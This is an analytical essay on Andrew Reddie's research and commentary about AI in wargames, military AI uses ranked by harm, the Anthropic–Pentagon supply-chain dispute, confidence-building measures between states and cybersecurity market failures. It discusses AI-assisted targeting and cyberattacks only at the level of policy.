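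Panda and Reddie say that none of these tasks requires a model to simulate human strategic judgement. Sorting notes doesn't, but predicting an adversary's response does, because it involves judging how people will behave. If training data make models predict escalation too often, an assistant could lead the players to expect it too often as well. Researchers would have to check the assistant's suggestions and, in an experiment, give the control and treatment groups the same assistant.

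League and Dawson accept that games between models reveal far more about models than about how humans would fight. But they object to limiting the definition of wargaming to human thinking, and would call it the study of "decision-maker cognition", because they expect teams of people and AI systems to make more of the decisions in future. A game that left out the AI member of such a team would omit part of the decision-maker.

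The name for these games matters less than what one can infer from them. When an official uses AI advice to make a decision, evidence about the model is evidence about part of the decision-making process, and the category-error argument is no longer a reason to ignore it. But a game between models can't show whether the official would take the advice. If a model recommended a nuclear strike in 20% of crises and officials followed one such recommendation in ten, that advice could add at most two percentage points to the rate of nuclear use, compared with up to 20 if they followed every one.

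How readily people follow such advice seems to depend on who they are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and reports that the military group had better-calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a head of government would behave with minutes to decide.

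In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues for studying the question through experimental wargames with human players, much like the test of decision-support software that Goldblum and Reddie had proposed. Researchers could also record what the players intended to do before they saw the model's recommendation, and what the model recommended. They could then tell whether the model changed the players' minds or merely agreed with them.

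## Military AI, cybersecurity and agreements between states

Reddie ranks military uses of AI by the harm a failure would cause, because an official who trusts a machine too much can do far more damage with some decisions than with others. He set out the ranking in *The AI-DOD Standoff and the Future of Autonomous Weapons at the Pentagon*, a Berkeley Risk and Security Lab podcast episode he recorded with his colleague Sarah Shoker in about mid-March 2026.

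### Military uses ordered by harm

Reddie puts logistics, maintenance and the sorting of intelligence at the low end. Armed forces have long used software to merge data from many sensors or predict when a part will break. He says that if the software sends supplies to the wrong place, or three days late, he gets yelled at "but nobody's going to die". Planning comes next, where software proposes courses of action or helps to write strategy, followed by targeting. He mentions the fear that a chatbot placed on top of a targeting algorithm will make people more casual about approving strikes. Critics have raised this fear about Gospel and Lavender, two systems the Israeli military used in Gaza.

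At the most autonomous end, software uses force by itself. Reddie's example is the small drones in Ukraine, cheap commercial quadcopters with a sensor and a vision algorithm. If the algorithm identifies an object as a Russian tank, the drone drops its munition without human approval. He adds that "AI" is too broad a label for this range of uses, because the algorithm on the drone has little in common with a program that plans deliveries.

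The ordering is a sensible guide to where human checks matter most, but it makes the low end look safer than it is. Late ammunition can get soldiers killed, and a mistake in sorted intelligence can end up in a list of targets. In the same conversation, Shoker gave the example of an American Tomahawk missile that hit a girls' school during the war with Iran and killed about 175 people, most of them children. As she recalled a New York Times investigation published that day, this happened because nobody had updated a database to show that the building was not a military target. Keeping records current is a mundane task, but the harm an error does depends on what other people and programs do with the output, as well as on the task itself.

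### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reddie and Shoker were discussing a public quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The military began using Claude in connection with its operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

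In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of the dispute that followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new wording, and on 26 February the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. The government also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

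Reddie thought the Pentagon and Anthropic had ordinary ways out of their contract, such as renegotiating it or letting it expire and starting again. Failing that, the unhappy party could have used a break clause and paid a penalty, which he guessed would be tens of millions of dollars. He found it strange that the Pentagon instead pressured Anthropic by asking its competitors to agree to all lawful uses. He also noted that the supply-chain label usually goes to foreign companies such as Huawei and ZTE.

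He had not seen the contract, so the break clause is an educated guess. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, confirms that the department did not use the normal procurement channels to wind down the relationship. But ending one contract would not have achieved everything the Pentagon wanted, because its exclusion of Claude also covers contractors who use the model in their Pentagon work. Reddie's remedies fit a dispute over contract terms better than a case in which the department believed Claude was a danger anywhere in its systems.

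The courts have split on whether the government acted lawfully. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the designation before her "illegal and baseless" and found it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Both rulings can stand because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

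The appeals panel split two to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably grant one. The outcome may matter little to the Pentagon's daily work. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the Pentagon was already preparing by September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October.

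### Office work or targeting

Reddie complained that the quarrel had given people the false impression that the military was running autonomous weapons on chatbots. He doubted that the models could do this. He said the government version of Claude mostly did back-office work, much as Berkeley students use it to help write essays. Such uses fall near the harmless end of his scale.

Anthropic's chief executive had described more important uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the Pentagon used Claude for "mission-critical applications" such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. However, a company has good reason to make its product sound important, and Reddie also counts intelligence analysis among the safer uses.

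Shoker's evidence is harder to reconcile with Reddie's view. She led OpenAI's geopolitics team before she joined the Berkeley lab, and she said it was by then nearly confirmed that language models had helped to select and prioritise targets in Iran. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a military decision-support system. Reddie may still be right that most of Claude's work is paperwork, but by his own measure a few uses in targeting matter more than any amount of it.

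Shoker thought this made Anthropic's two prohibitions "not a high bar to clear". They restate existing US policy and leave out what she considered the more immediate danger, language models inside decision-support systems. The models produce false information and have biases, and the people using them may trust them too much or too little. The pace of targeting makes errors harder to catch. According to reports she cited, the United States could select 1,000 targets a day. Spending an hour checking each one would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts, and Shoker doubted that human reviewers could do much to protect civilians at that rate. She still supported Anthropic's lawsuit because she thought the government had overreached.

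She acknowledged that outsiders knew little about Claude's role. Maven might have produced 1,000 targets a day without a language model, with Claude only retrieving them from a database. Or Claude might have been combining intelligence from several sources, which would give it a much larger part in choosing targets.

Reddie responded by asking whether the language model was in effect a new user interface on an older targeting tool, a question that improves on his own ordering. If so, the officer would be querying a model that queries the data the officer used to consult directly, and errors could arise at each connection. Researchers have mostly studied whether people trust the machine too much. Reddie suggested that they also need to study the faults that come from stacking one system on another.

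Suppose, for example, that the officer's query, the model's handling of it and the underlying data are each right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, about 94% of the answers will be right, which leaves around 59 mistakes in 1,000 targets. Even with a perfect model, about 40 would remain, so testing the model alone would miss most of them.

### Confidence-building measures

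The same AI model can write memos and rank targets, so a foreign government that learns the Pentagon has bought it still knows very little about how it will be used. Governments that misread each other in this way can end up in a war that neither wanted. Reddie prefers to respond with confidence-building measures, which need no treaty or vote in Congress. A few countries can begin without waiting for the rest, though any of them can also stop at any time.

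The fullest list of confidence-building measures comes from the workshop that the Berkeley lab held with OpenAI in 2023. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) wrote up the proceedings in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, with contributors from companies including Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper uses the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 to show how people and machines can fail together. The Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes at first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and the ship's crew shot it down, killing 290 civilians. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but he said nothing because he trusted the system over his own judgment. After a disaster like that, the other side has to guess whether it was an accident.

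The participants proposed six measures:

- crisis hotlines;
- sharing reports of incidents;
- system cards, which are documents that describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results;
- watermarks and other records of where a piece of content came from;
- joint red teaming and table-top exercises;
- sharing datasets and evaluations.

If an AI-assisted system fired on another country's ship, the two governments could use a hotline to establish who or what had made the decision before either retaliated. But a hotline works only if both sides see the call as a way of reducing danger. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary. One explanation that Shoker and colleagues cite is that officers in the Chinese system try above all to avoid blame for a mistake.

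The other measures also have gaps, most of which the proceedings describe. The participants could not settle what would count as an "incident", or why a government would report its own. Outsiders have trouble verifying a system card, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. Watermarks are easy to damage, since compressing an image can remove some of them. States could still promise to mark their own diplomatic material, even if nobody else did.

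### Exchanging test results

*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and two colleagues, 2024) developed the last two measures into a proposal that governments exchange the results of red teaming and evaluations. The paper appeared in March 2024, a day before the first meeting of countries that had signed a US-led declaration on responsible military AI. Its precedent is the exchange of missile-launch notices between Washington and Moscow, which began in the Cold War and which Russia kept up after it invaded Ukraine.

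The exchange could start with results alone, which show what a model does but not how its makers built it. Governments could also hold private exercises in which each side watches the other's model at work. If trust grew, they could share their red teams' prompts. The four authors see a particular benefit in disclosing faults early. If a disclosed fault later caused an incident, the government responsible could more easily persuade others that it had not attacked on purpose.

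However, a dishonest government could use a list of known faults as a ready excuse, and an enemy could exploit those faults. The missile analogy is also weaker than it looks. Other countries can detect a launch with satellites and radar and compare it with the notice, but they cannot check an evaluation carried out in secret or whether the military changed the model afterwards. Joint exercises would help them check the evaluation but not detect later changes to the model.

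Shoker and colleagues also concede that tests reveal only part of what a model can do, because nobody has time to try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts. If testers try 3,000 prompts and see no failure, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, and only for prompts like theirs. At that rate, a system handling 1,000 targets a day would fail about once a day.

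The second limit is political, because states will join only if they agree on what the risks are, and in 2024 they did not. The four hope that sharing test results would produce agreement, but this is close to circular, since governments would have to value the exchange before they had seen what they could learn from it. Starting among allies would avoid this problem but do less to prevent accidental war, since allies are the countries least likely to fight each other by mistake. China, meanwhile, had answered the American declaration with its own initiative.

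Governments' next steps roughly followed that division. The American and British AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing, and that November they published joint test results for one of Anthropic's models. This resembles the proposed exchange, though the institutes are civilian bodies. The United States and China took smaller steps that year. Their officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May, and in November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful, but it gave neither country any data about the other's systems.

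The proposal also depends on the AI companies, which build the models and do much of the testing. But in its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon sought to stop the companies' usage policies from interfering unnecessarily with military operations. After what happened to Anthropic, a company that sells to the military may be less willing to tell foreign governments about its model's weaknesses.

### Cybersecurity

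Companies also hide weaknesses from one another, and Reddie's work on cybersecurity policy, mostly with Vinod Aggarwal, starts from the resulting market failures. In Defense One's *The US Needs an Industrial Policy for Cybersecurity* (2019), they argued that the market supplies too little cybersecurity because skilled workers are scarce, firms often do not know their own vulnerabilities, and breached firms keep quiet to protect their reputations. They wanted the US government to spend more on research and training and to set clearer rules on sharing information. They knew that industries abuse such arguments. In the 1950s, American wool producers sought protection on the grounds that the country would need up to 200 million blankets after an atomic war. Technology companies might do the same, since Aggarwal and Reddie (2018), in *Comparative industrial policy and cybersecurity*, found that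 established technology firms have a privileged position in lobbying the US government.

The evidence for the market failure is too thin to support the policy. Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025), in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, accept that such failures exist but describe the literature as mostly anecdotes and examples. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a Mercatus Center paper, argues that the alleged failures are much smaller than they appear, so naive regulation could do more harm than good. A shortage of workers, for example, does not prove that the market has failed, because higher pay may eventually fix it. The case for a market failure is stronger when a company's carelessness hurts other people. The ransomware attack that shut down Colonial Pipeline in 2021 affected millions of Americans, including many who were not its customers. But subsidies for the cybersecurity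 industry would not necessarily make a pipeline company buy more protection. Healey and colleagues suggest incentives and legal liability for such harms.

Reddie returned to the subject in June 2026 on the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab podcast, where he discussed Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). It examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. His main conclusion was that AI now lets even a weak attacker do something fairly sophisticated. A foreign criminal can write a phishing email in fluent English, for example. He recalled that only about 16% of the attackers used Claude for the harder job of moving through a network after breaking in. Reddie warned that people who choose to use AI may have been more skilled to begin with, and that Anthropic could not count the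 attackers it failed to catch. The first caveat is serious by the standard he sets for wargames, because there was no control group of attackers who did not use AI. His advice would apply even if AI had not made the attackers more capable. He wants operators of dams, power grids and water plants to keep their control equipment separate from internet-connected systems, and he thinks that AI companies' growing knowledge of how attackers use their tools could help others to prepare.
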